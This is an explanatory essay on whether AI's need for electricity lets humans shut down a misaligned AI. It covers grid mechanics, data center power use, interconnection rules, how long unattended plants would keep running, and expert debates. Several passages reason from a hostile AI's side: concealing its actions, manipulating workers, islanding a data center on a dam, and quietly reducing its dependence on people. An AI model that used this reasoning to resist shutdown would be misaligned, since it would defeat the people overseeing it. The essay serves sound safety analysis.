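# Does AI's need for electricity give humans a lasting check on misaligned AI?

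## What is the claim that electricity gives humans a late check on AI?

AI systems run on computers, which stop working without electricity. The largest systems run in data centers, buildings that hold thousands of specialized chips and can draw as much power as a city. People operate most of the power plants, grids and fuel supplies that these buildings depend on. Some conclude that humanity keeps a check on AI even after other safeguards have failed. They argue that people could cut the power to an AI that turned against them, and that an AI that killed the people who run its power supply would soon lose power.

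Loose versions of the idea are common in public debate. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, quoted President Trump's assurance that we "always have something to stop them", and replied that strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. Judging either remark requires some background on the kind of AI at issue and how electricity reaches it.

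A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Much misaligned behavior is harmless or merely annoying. The serious worry is loss of control, in which human oversight no longer constrains an autonomous AI system. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts a stricter definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If cutting the power restores control, then regaining it was extremely costly but not impossible. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, distinguish loss of control from human misuse and ordinary breakdowns, because in those cases the authorities can order an owner to act.

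### From fuel to chip

Most power plants make electricity by turning a shaft that drives a generator. Burning gas can spin a turbine directly, coal and nuclear plants boil water and use the steam, and dams and wind farms use moving water and air. Solar panels make electricity directly from light. Drillers, miners and pipeline crews supply the fuel, and control room operators start and stop the machines, watch the gauges and deal with faults. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers* lists about 29,800 power plant operators in the United States in 2025, and another 5,200 who run nuclear reactors. Reactor operators need a federal license and have to earn a new one if they move to another plant.

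Electricity travels from the plant over transmission lines at high voltage, which reduces the energy lost on the way. The lines end at substations, which condition the electricity and can hold switches and protective equipment, according to the EPA's *Electricity Delivery and its Environmental Impacts*. About 8,600 American distributors and dispatchers control the flow. They issue switching orders, which are instructions to open or close particular connections, and respond when a line or transformer fails. A much larger group, 127,400 people in 2024 according to the bureau's *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers*, installs and repairs the lines.

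A big data center often has its own substation. On site, transformers lower the voltage again, and cables carry the current to racks of servers, where power supplies convert it and reduce the voltage to about one volt at the chip. Some of the electricity is used for cooling, because the chips turn nearly all the power they use into heat. Batteries and generators provide backup if the outside supply fails. Electricians and technicians maintain all this equipment.

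Most local grids connect to one another for reliability, as the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Electricity in the US* notes. A data center on the grid therefore draws on a shared pool of power, and closing one power station will not normally cut off its electricity. To shut down one data center without cutting power to the town next door, someone would have to act at the data center's substation or inside the building.

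The chips that use this electricity do two jobs, training and inference. In training, computers work through enormous amounts of data and adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a question or to carry out a week of work as an agent. Colgan and colleagues point out that serving a model to users takes far less computing than training it. Many sites that could never have trained a given system could therefore still run it, and they are harder to spot because they tend to be smaller. An AI that is causing trouble is doing inference, so shutting down the site that trained it may not affect copies running elsewhere.

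### Power, energy and the balance of the grid

Engineers measure power in watts and energy in watt-hours. Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity at a given moment, and energy is the total it uses over time. For example, a 40-watt bulb that burns for five hours uses 200 watt-hours, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity*. A megawatt is a million watts and a gigawatt is a billion. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, notes that manufacturers rate generators and transformers in units of power because the ratings describe how much the equipment can handle at once, while fuel purchases and household bills are in units of energy.

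A battery's power and its stored energy both matter when a data center loses its grid connection. A data center that needs 100 megawatts cannot run on a battery that delivers only 20 megawatts, however much energy the battery holds. A battery that delivers the full 100 megawatts and stores 50 megawatt-hours can run it for half an hour. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centers worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours (trillion watt-hours) in 2024, around 1.5 percent of global electricity. That is an average draw of about 47 gigawatts over the year. Much of this electricity went to streaming, storage, banking and other ordinary computing, so the total is an upper limit on AI's use that year.

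Supply also has to match demand every second, because the wires store almost no energy. When customers draw more power than the plants are producing, the difference comes from the momentum of the spinning generators, which slow down. The frequency of the current then falls below its normal value, 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers draw too little, the generators speed up. Operators correct small drifts through dispatch, which means continuously deciding which plants run and how much they produce. Large drifts can damage machinery, so protective equipment automatically disconnects plants or customers. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on operations research and AI, describes this balance as one of the conditions that grid operators must maintain at all times, under binding reliability standards, even when equipment fails.

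The grid's need for correction every second both supports and weakens the claim. The grid seems to need people, although much of the fastest correction is already automatic. Grid operators are also used to cutting off customers to save the rest of the grid, which they call load shedding. But suddenly disconnecting a very large data center disturbs the grid, because power plants are then producing power that nobody is using.

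### Cutting the power and needing the people

The claim contains two different ideas, and a lot of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A deliberate cut-off happens when humans intentionally disconnect power to a chosen AI system or facility, much as a landlord might shut off a tenant's heating. Dependence on human upkeep is AI's need for people to operate, repair and fuel its power supply, whether or not anyone tries to cut it. Similarly, a tenant who cannot repair the boiler needs the landlord alive, even if the landlord never shuts off the heating.

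To cut off an AI's power, people have to notice the danger, choose a target, have the authority to act and reach the switch. A cut-off can be quick and selective, though. AI's dependence on human upkeep requires none of these steps. It would hold even if every human were fooled, because an unrepaired transformer fails whatever people believe. But it works slowly and does not single out the dangerous machine. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, argues from this dependence that an AI that killed everyone would destroy its own means of survival. That gives a far-sighted AI a reason not to exterminate people, but it gives people no way to stop an AI that keeps them alive and working.

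An AI could need human labor without obeying humans. The Spectator reports the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of the idea that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first and might manipulate them to get what it needed. It might not need to manipulate them much, since many people already do such work for a living. An essay in Live Science, *We're the best servants anyone could dream of*, observes that hordes of people spend their working lives building server farms and expanding the power sources for them. Workers could use AI's need for upkeep as a check only if they knew what they were sustaining and agreed to stop, and such a strike would be a deliberate cut-off.

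### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. A dangerous AI needs a lot of electricity.
2. People run the supply of that electricity.
3. People can find the right load and cut it in time.
4. All of this stays true until late in a takeover.

The deliberate cut-off requires all four conditions. Dependence on upkeep doesn't require the finding and cutting, and it holds even if AI needs only a modest amount of power, as long as only people can supply it. Someone can therefore reject the cut-off and still believe in the dependence, and evidence for one often doesn't support the other.

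How much electricity a dangerous AI needs depends partly on measurable quantities, such as the power training sites draw, the energy inference takes, and how fast both are changing. It also depends on how the AI would win. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could still prevail by outnumbering people and commanding more resources. Such a force would need a huge number of chips running at once, and therefore a power supply that is hard to hide. A system much more intelligent than people might need few copies and so use less power. The premise is therefore strongest for less capable AI, and we can't learn which kind we will face by measuring electricity use.

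The job counts above show that people work in the electricity supply, but not how soon it would fail if they left. Evidence on that has to come from strikes, epidemics and the engineering of unattended plants. The work is also changing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that some dispatcher tasks, such as rerouting power during an outage, lend themselves to automation, though it expects that the grid will still need some human dispatchers.

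The claim is most disputed on whether people could find the load and cut it in time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that proposals to "just switch it off" assume that people will identify the danger in time, trace it to equipment they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. The evidence on this point comes from law, emergency planning, past blackouts and the design of backup power.

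There is not much dispute that shutting down an AI locally is technically feasible. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats shutdown as fairly straightforward if the AI is confined to data centers, but the authorities first have to learn which hardware it is running on. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial" but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. He added that even where a switch exists, owners have an incentive not to use it, since they would lose money and market position. Colgan and colleagues conclude that US officials cannot currently cut an AI's power quickly and lawfully.

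The harm from cutting electricity depends on how much has to lose power. Gruetzemacher places the disruption of a single data center in the mildest of three classes of response. Shutting down power infrastructure on a wide scale belongs in the most severe class, because it would disrupt medical care, food and water for perhaps billions of people. People who talk about an "off-switch" usually picture shutting down a single data center. If the AI has spread and nobody knows where, only a wide-scale shutdown remains, and a government would have to be very sure before ordering one.

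The evidence on whether this check will last is less certain because it concerns the future. It includes construction plans for private power plants, progress in robotics, the automation of grids, and forecasts. This question also differs from most forecasting because an AI could have a stake in the outcome. An AI with long-term plans would have good reason to reduce its dependence on people, and it could do much of this through ordinary commercial projects that people already want.

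### What "late" means

"Late" means during a takeover, after an AI has begun to act against humans but before it can do without them. Before then, humans need no special check because the developer can simply stop running the model, and afterwards no check of this kind remains. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could survive and grow with no human labor. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, disagree by decades about when self-sufficient AI will arrive.

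The two kinds of check could end at different times. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist on the other side of that exchange, thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, a decade or more before robots could do all the work affordably. He doubts that people would put up with it. In such a society, the AI would still depend entirely on human upkeep, but people might have long since lost the ability to cut it off deliberately. The same would be true of a more ordinary arrangement, such as a data center with its own power plant and a well-paid crew who see no reason to stop work.

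The period in which people can use a power cut to stop an AI can also be shorter because it starts late. An AI that has begun to act against people will probably try to conceal it, and no one will order a power cut until they notice.

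## How much power does AI need, and what ties it to the grid?

The AI industry's total electricity use is only weak evidence that a dangerous AI needs a lot of power, because the total covers many competing systems and over a billion users. The need for a grid connection gives people more control over how fast AI grows than over AI that is already running.

### World and US consumption

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) from the International Energy Agency (IEA). That was about 1.7 percent of the 28,600 terawatt-hours the world used that year, a total reported in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The IEA expects data centers to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3 percent of the world total.

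Electricity consumption is growing fastest at AI-focused data centers, where it rose by 50 percent in 2025 and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf 2026), a slide presentation of the same research, shows consumption at conventional data centers growing by only 40 percent from 2025 to 2030. Both growth rates fit the IEA's totals if AI-focused data centers used about 170 terawatt-hours in 2025, which is a little over a third of all data center consumption and an average draw of about 19 gigawatts. Their share would be slightly more than half by 2030. This split is approximate because conventional data centers also run some AI and the published growth rates are rounded. The energy needed for a given AI task is falling steeply, but consumption is still rising because people are giving AI more work, and more demanding work.

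The most detailed estimate for the United States comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). The report multiplies the number of installed machines by the power each one draws, then adds cooling and other overheads. It estimates that American data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. Its central projection for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8 percent, within a range of 521 to 843 terawatt-hours. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how heavily inference chips will be used. If they are busier than the central case assumes, and draw more power while idle, the 2030 figure rises to 782 terawatt-hours with the same number of machines.

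Other estimates differ widely. The Energy Institute, an industry body, estimated that US data centers used nearly 313 terawatt-hours in 2025 (McCarthy 2026). The International Data Center Authority estimated 256, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*. The Energy Institute also put the US share of the world total at nearly 40 percent, which implies about 800 terawatt-hours worldwide, far above the IEA's 485. The sources agree that consumption is growing quickly, but their estimates differ too much for any exact figure to be reliable.

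### The largest campuses

The research group Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of individual sites in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The biggest site running in November is the New Carlisle campus of Amazon and Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The data center figures cover only the computing hardware. Epoch AI usually adds 20 percent for cooling and other overheads at an Amazon site, which would bring New Carlisle to about 1,240 megawatts.

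The planned sites are larger. In 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts, and New Carlisle should grow to 1,925. OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico and Meta's Hyperion should also pass 1,600 that year. Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. Its estimates are rough even for running sites, and about 80 percent of those estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

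Announcements are a much worse guide, because a developer can announce a campus, or ask several utilities for power, long before committing to build anything. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., has to work out which projects are real. It has no queue for new loads and relies on what local utilities submit. In its latest review, PJM (2026) required those utilities to report the contract status of their projects and to ask customers whether they had filed duplicate requests elsewhere. For the next few years of its forecast, it looks for firm commitments, such as to construction, and treats later projects as less certain. The IEA found that planned gigawatt-scale sites in the Middle East add up to about ten times the region's entire installed capacity.

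Smith and colleagues estimate that operating data centers use around 50 percent of their interconnection capacity, the maximum they have arranged to take from the grid, because operators keep a lot in reserve for equipment failures and maintenance. A headline about "a gigawatt of AI" may therefore refer to an announcement, a contract, installed equipment or actual consumption, and only the last is electricity that someone could cut off today.

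### One gigawatt for a year

Suppose a campus can draw 1 gigawatt, cooling included, and has a load factor of 80 percent. This means that its average draw over the year is 80 percent of its maximum. A year has 8,760 hours, so the campus uses:

1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ 7,000 gigawatt-hours, or 7 terawatt-hours

An American household uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so the campus uses about as much electricity as 670,000 households. A large 1-gigawatt nuclear reactor, averaging 90 percent of its capacity over the year, produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours, and the campus would use almost nine-tenths of that. At a load factor of 50 percent, the campus would use 4.4 terawatt-hours, as much as about 420,000 households and a little over half of the reactor's output.

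A gigawatt campus is a huge customer for the local utility, but the 7 terawatt-hours it uses in a year is only about 1.4 percent of what data centers worldwide used in 2025 and 0.02 percent of all electricity. A general power shortage would not reliably stop an AI that needed one such campus, because its owner could outbid almost everyone else for so small a share. To stop the AI, people would have to cut off power to that particular site.

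### How a data center gets connected

Interconnection is the process of studying, permitting and building the link between a large user and the grid. The developer first applies, usually to the local utility, giving the location, the maximum draw and the date it wants power.

Engineers at the utility and the regional grid operator then simulate the grid with the new load attached. They check whether any line or transformer would overload, whether the voltage would sag, and whether the system would survive the sudden loss of a major line or power plant while the new site was drawing its maximum power. A load the size of a city will often fail some of these tests, so the studies also identify upgrades that would fix the problem, such as heavier wires on an existing route, a new substation or a new transmission line. The parties also have to agree on who pays for the upgrades.

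The next step is construction. A new line needs land, permits and often the consent of several local governments. The site needs high-voltage transformers and switchgear, the breakers and switches that connect a circuit and interrupt it when something goes wrong. In the last step, energization, crews test the protective equipment, close the breakers and let the site start drawing power, often in stages as the owner installs more servers.

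The process therefore gives every large site breakers that can disconnect it. Crews close these breakers on the first day, and someone could open them later to cut the site off deliberately.

The IEA reports that waits for a grid connection can reach five to ten years in many jurisdictions. Transformers alone take two to three years to arrive, because factories have more orders than they can fill. In PJM's region, the studies required before anyone builds an upgrade are on course to take about two years. Speculative applications lengthen the delay, because engineers have to study projects that nobody will build, and each withdrawal can change the results for the rest. Local opposition adds to the delay. In the second quarter of 2025, 20 American projects worth an estimated $98 billion were blocked or delayed, according to figures the IEA cites. Many developers have responded by planning to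 generate their own power on site.

### Federal rules for large loads

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission in the United States, has long had standard procedures for connecting power plants, but it left the connection of large customers mostly to utilities and states. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider national rules for customers that draw more than 20 megawatts. According to FERC, one proposal was to offer faster studies, perhaps within 60 days, to sites that agree to use less grid power when the operator needs them to, which is called curtailment. Another would make large customers pay the full cost of the upgrades they require.

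FERC took a narrower route in June 2026, ordering the regional grid operators either to defend their existing rules or to explain how they would fix them. The version addressed to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), set a deadline of 60 days. It also suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak of at least 50 megawatts at a single site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts and not paired with its own power plant. PJM had forecast that its peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 of them. As the law firm Willkie points out in *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026), the orders do not create a single national set of terms. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their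 Rules*, reported that FERC had stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but had put the operators on a "short leash".

Under a separate plan, PJM would have curtailed large loads that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reported objections that the curtailment rules intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might discriminate between customers. This matters for the off-switch argument because it shows that the authority to cut a data center's power is contested even when the purpose is routine grid reliability.

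The operators filed five different sets of proposed reforms on November 16 (Patel 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM wants to study new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while others focused on flexible loads, cost transparency or rules for customers that bring their own capacity (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM has asked FERC to rule within 120 days, by mid-March 2027 (PJM 2026). As of early December 2026, the federal rules are still unsettled, and the proposals mostly aim to connect data centers faster.

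### What the grid connection gives people

The biggest AI sites are very hard to hide. Epoch AI finds them through company announcements, permits and satellite images, and can often infer a site's power from visible cooling equipment. It publishes the results in an open database, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so a government could list the sites without spying. The sites are also easy to reach. Kauf's slides show that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people. AI data centers also use electricity in a distinctive way. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that their server load can repeatedly swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. A utility could in principle recognize that pattern at the meter, although the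 batteries that many sites are installing to smooth the swings would make it harder to detect.

Smaller sites could still run a finished model. Epoch AI includes only sites of roughly 100 megawatts or more at full size, and it warns that the sites below this threshold can together use a significant amount of power. A site below 50 megawatts would also fall outside FERC's suggested definition of a large load.

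Slow grid connections limit how quickly an AI could expand. A misaligned system that wanted ten more campuses would have to wait for studies, transformers and power lines, and many people would have to sign off. But the delay hasn't stopped AI's growth so far. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, partly because newer chips do more computing per watt.

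The bigger weakness is that most of this leverage comes before the site starts running. An official can refuse a permit and a utility can decline to build a line, but once the site has power, it needs no further approval from either to keep it. If every American regulator stopped approving new connections tomorrow, New Carlisle would still have its gigawatt. Flexible service could change this a little, because customers that accept it must be able to draw less from the grid when conditions require, which would give grid operators a tested way to reduce a particular site's load. However, the procedure exists to relieve a strained grid, and a site could comply by switching to its own generators and keeping all its chips running.

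The industry's total consumption is also a poor measure of what one dangerous system would need. AI-focused sites used roughly 170 terawatt-hours in 2025 to run the models of competing companies, for work ranging from training runs to writing emails. Epoch AI cautions that even a single campus is not necessarily devoted to one training run, since operators can divide it among many users and jobs. A system that used a tenth of a one-gigawatt campus would draw around 100 megawatts. If it displaced other work on the same chips, the site's total power use might not change, and the grid operator can see only that total, not what the computers are doing.

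## How long would AI keep running if people stopped running the power system?

Jeffrey Heninger's argument that an AI would doom itself by killing everyone depends on how long electricity would last without people and what the AI could do in the meantime.

### Heninger's argument and its critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dying at the same moment. Heninger replied in an AI Impacts post that both sides can lose a conflict. Power plants and grids have many parts that break, and people make and install the replacements. An AI without people would also eventually run out of working chips, which Heninger estimates last five to seven years.

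One objection Heninger considers is that the AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but he thinks it could not be sure of its skills without practice. Most people have hands capable of any manual trade, he notes, but they still have to learn the trade. Even with excellent robots, an AI that had never repaired a turbine would be relying on an untested skill to keep running.

If an AI practiced making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid before people stopped running the power system, they could catch it. Heninger thinks this would be much easier to detect than whether the AI is lying about its goals. The AI could instead enslave or persuade the workers it needed until it had learned their skills. But those workers live all over the world, so this would be harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing. Finally, the AI might not care whether it survived. Heninger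 accepts this but adds that an AI with no long-term goals also has less reason to seize the world's resources, which is the usual explanation of why it would kill everyone.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that Heninger overstates the AI's difficulties because he never tried to solve them from the AI's side. Byrnes agrees that an AI seeking power would need people for some time, and he finds the question of how long interesting. But he thinks anyone who seriously tried to solve the AI's problems would find partial solutions to many of them.

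The criticism is most convincing about practice. Heninger expects people to be alarmed by an AI learning to maintain its own supply chain, but an AI could learn much of this while working for companies that want to save on labor. Heninger's point about confidence holds up better. An AI that had maintained a thousand turbines but had never made a replacement blade would still be guessing whether it could make one.

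### How long each kind of plant would last

In an online exchange, one commenter wrote that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI, because the electricity would go off soon afterwards. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, replied that solar panels would last indefinitely with no intervention and that hydroelectric and nuclear plants could run by themselves for weeks or months. Gwern also thought that, rather than let the grid crash, the AI could run much of it remotely, shut the rest down in an orderly way, store energy in advance or build its own power supply, and that it would need only one working site to rebuild from. The commenter, who had been thinking of days or weeks, conceded that months were plausible. Others in similar debates have insisted that grids would collapse within days.

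The fullest engineering estimate comes from *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, SDStaff Una's answer to a newspaper column's reader. Una drew on many months spent in power plant control rooms and assumed that the staff disappeared within a few hours. The estimates date from the mid-2000s, when coal supplied about half of American electricity. Coal's share is far smaller now, but the plants still work in much the same way.

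Coal plants would fail early. Bulldozers push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers above the burners. Full bunkers hold enough for 8 hours to a little over a day, and a plant can start losing output after 2 to 4 hours if the coal is unevenly spread. The control room also receives a critical alarm every 1 to 3 hours on average. Some are minor, such as a reminder to flush the ash system, but others warn of overheated steam. Una expected many unattended coal plants to trip (shut down automatically and disconnect from the grid) within 12 to 18 hours.

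Gas turbines need less attention. Una once worked at a plant whose simple turbines ran for three days at a time almost by themselves. Combined-cycle plants, which use the turbine's waste heat to make steam, have more parts and might last a day or two. Most gas plants store little or no fuel on site, so they depend on pipelines. The experts Una asked thought most pipelines would hold their pressure for only 1 to 3 days without people, and perhaps less if the pipeline's own electrical equipment lost power.

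Hydroelectric plants have simple controls, and the water behind the dam can last for weeks or months. Una expected most to run for days or weeks. A few might run far longer. In an answer reposted as *The last human light* (2021), Randall Munroe cites a Hoover Dam operator who told a television program that the dam would run on autopilot for several years. Munroe guesses that clogged water intakes or worn machinery would eventually stop it. That is one operator's guess about an exceptional dam, so Una's estimate is a better guide to the rest. Nuclear plants carry more than a year's fuel, but the two operators Una consulted expected a reactor to run unattended for only a few days to a week.

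Wind and solar plants need no fuel deliveries, but Munroe expects the gearboxes of most wind turbines to seize up eventually. Solar panels have no moving parts and can work for decades, but an inverter has to convert their output to alternating current. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) distinguishes grid-forming inverters, which can set the voltage on a dead network, from grid-following inverters, which supply power only once the network is live. If the grid failed, panels with grid-following inverters would stop delivering power even in full sun.

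On these figures, Gwern is right about the panels themselves, roughly right about dams and too generous about reactors. But Una's figures are for plants with nobody in the control room, while Gwern imagines an AI running them. Una's answer about a slower disaster, in which operators have some warning, is more relevant to that case. The operators would split the grid into islands, cut off whole districts, switch off non-critical alarms and ignore emissions limits. The average plant's coal pile would last 45 to 60 days, or more than six months at reduced output. Reactors could run for perhaps a year, and dams until an essential part failed. An AI that controlled the plants' software could do much of this. But it could not push coal into a bunker or clear a clogged intake unless someone had already automated those jobs.

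### How one failure spreads

A grid can fail long before its last power plant does. When one plant shuts down unexpectedly, the grid's frequency falls, and if it falls far enough, other plants disconnect too, making the power shortage worse. Lines can fail in a similar way, because when one goes out, its power shifts to neighboring lines and may overload them. In the North American blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants went down within a few hours, even though staff were trying to contain it.

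Operators can often stop this by cutting demand early. When a winter storm left Texas short of electricity in February 2021, operators disconnected customers to bring demand down to what the plants could supply (Crump 2022, *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?*). Automatic equipment also disconnects customers, but only as a last resort and according to settings engineers chose in advance.

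Those settings failed in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the sequence in its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed within a second by 928 megawatts across five provinces. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had lost its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco, and the whole system was collapsing. The three losses totaled about 8 percent of Spain's scheduled demand, which *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) puts at about 25,000 megawatts.

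The problem was too much voltage, not too little power. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current system without doing useful work. Each generator that disconnected because of high voltage stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Load shedding couldn't help because disconnecting customers doesn't lower the voltage. The Spanish operator had equipment that could have lowered it, but staff switched it by hand, and about 42 percent of its capacity was still unconnected at 12:32.

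Much of the lost generation was wind and solar, but UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects the popular explanation that Spain had too much renewable energy. A full staff was on duty but could do almost nothing in those 24 seconds, which is some evidence against the view that a grid needs people at every moment. Faster automatic controls might have prevented the collapse, and an AI could in principle provide them.

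Una guessed that the whole North American grid would last about a day, with scattered blackouts within 4 to 6 hours, instability across much of the system within 12, and no power in most places within 24, apart from a few rural areas near dams. Plants today need less attention on average, so the grid might last somewhat longer. It seems unlikely to last for months, because pipelines would lose pressure and storms would bring down lines that nobody would repair.

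The effects of a partial loss of staff would be slower and harder to predict. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical severe pandemic in which utilities suffer small blackouts for weeks because they cannot repair storm damage quickly. Eventually the mismatch between supply and demand grows too large, plants shut down automatically, and too few workers remain to restart them. Recent pandemics have come nowhere near this. *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics* (Wormuth, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that the 2009 flu was too mild to test the utilities' plans. In March 2020, the utility National Grid isolated 200 workers at a secret location in the northeastern United States, then replaced them with another 200 at the end of the month.

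### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power plants need electricity to start, so a grid that has lost all power cannot restart on its own. *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* (2026) describes the usual recovery procedure, called a black start. Operators divide the grid into sections. In each section, they start a plant that needs no outside power, typically a hydroelectric plant or a gas turbine, and use its output to start the others. They reconnect customers in stages and finally synchronize the sections' alternating currents so that the sections can be connected.

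A mistake at any stage can black out a section again. Reconnecting each group of customers lowers the frequency, and if the group is too large, the plant may trip. Customers also draw more power than usual at first, partly because many refrigerators and air conditioners start at the same time.

Spain and Portugal restarted their grids under good conditions, with full staff and working grids in neighboring countries. France supplied up to 2,000 megawatts and Morocco 900, as Linnert and colleagues report. Portugal also had a 990-megawatt gas plant that it kept purely as a reserve. Even so, some of the first black-start attempts failed and certain lines tripped repeatedly, according to Power Peak Digest. Spain's transmission system was not fully back until 4:00 the next morning, more than 15 hours after the collapse. The four Spanish reactors that had been running played no part in the restart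 because they had shut down and were using emergency generators to run their cooling systems.

Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the investigation, thought this recovery was quite rapid. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that he still wanted more black-start tests, as well as telecommunications that would work for at least 24 hours in a blackout. An AI trying to restart a grid without people would depend on the same telecommunications and have nobody to send when a plant failed to start, so for now a grid it let collapse would probably stay down. Batteries with grid-forming inverters could make restarting easier, but *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* notes that current restoration plans largely leave storage out.

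### One plant and one data center

The grid's collapse matters much less to an AI that has already separated its own power supply from the grid. Running a site on its own generation while disconnected from the grid is called islanding. During the 2003 blackout, operators kept an island of nearly 6,000 megawatts running in western New York and later used it to restart the surrounding grid. Una stresses that the island survived only because people isolated it. An AI that controlled the right switches might isolate a site in the same way, or it could choose one that already ran independently of the grid.

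The site would not have to be huge. Castelo de Bode, a hydroelectric plant that helped restore power in southern Portugal, has a capacity of 159 megawatts, enough for an AI system that needed 100. The servers' power use would swing sharply, with no other customers or generators to absorb the swings, so the AI would need batteries or a steadier workload to keep from shutting down its only plant.

After that, how long the AI keeps running depends on repairs. A large data center can lose many servers and keep working, since the AI can move its work to the machines that remain. The power supply has fewer spares, and a new transformer takes two to three years to arrive even now, while people are still making them. An islanded dam could therefore power an AI for weeks, and a very reliable one might do so for years, until something broke that the AI couldn't fix.

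The two sides of the online dispute were partly talking about different things. "Days" is a reasonable estimate of how long a whole unattended grid would keep running, and "weeks or months" is reasonable for a well-chosen dam. Heninger's conclusion follows easily if the AI needs the grid. If the AI has its own site, he also has to show that it could not develop a way to make repairs before the site failed.

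Some people in these debates think an AI could survive the collapse of the grid starting with very little equipment. They imagine a human-level AI running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots that scavenge more chips and panels from empty buildings. This example assumes the robots can wire up equipment, repair one another and build more robots from salvaged parts. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee's main disagreements include whether such robots are close.

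### When AI could do the work itself

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes self-sufficient AI as AI that could outlast the sudden death of every human. It would have to maintain its power supply, mine quartz, make chips from it and build new data centers. If people had kept the work of building and maintaining power plants for themselves, even a highly capable AI might not be able to build and deploy robots in time to save the grid. Cotra doubts that this gap between what AI can do and what it is used for would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies are eager to automate their own supply chain.

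Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and more likely than not would arrive within ten. In his debate with her, Lee put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never arrive.

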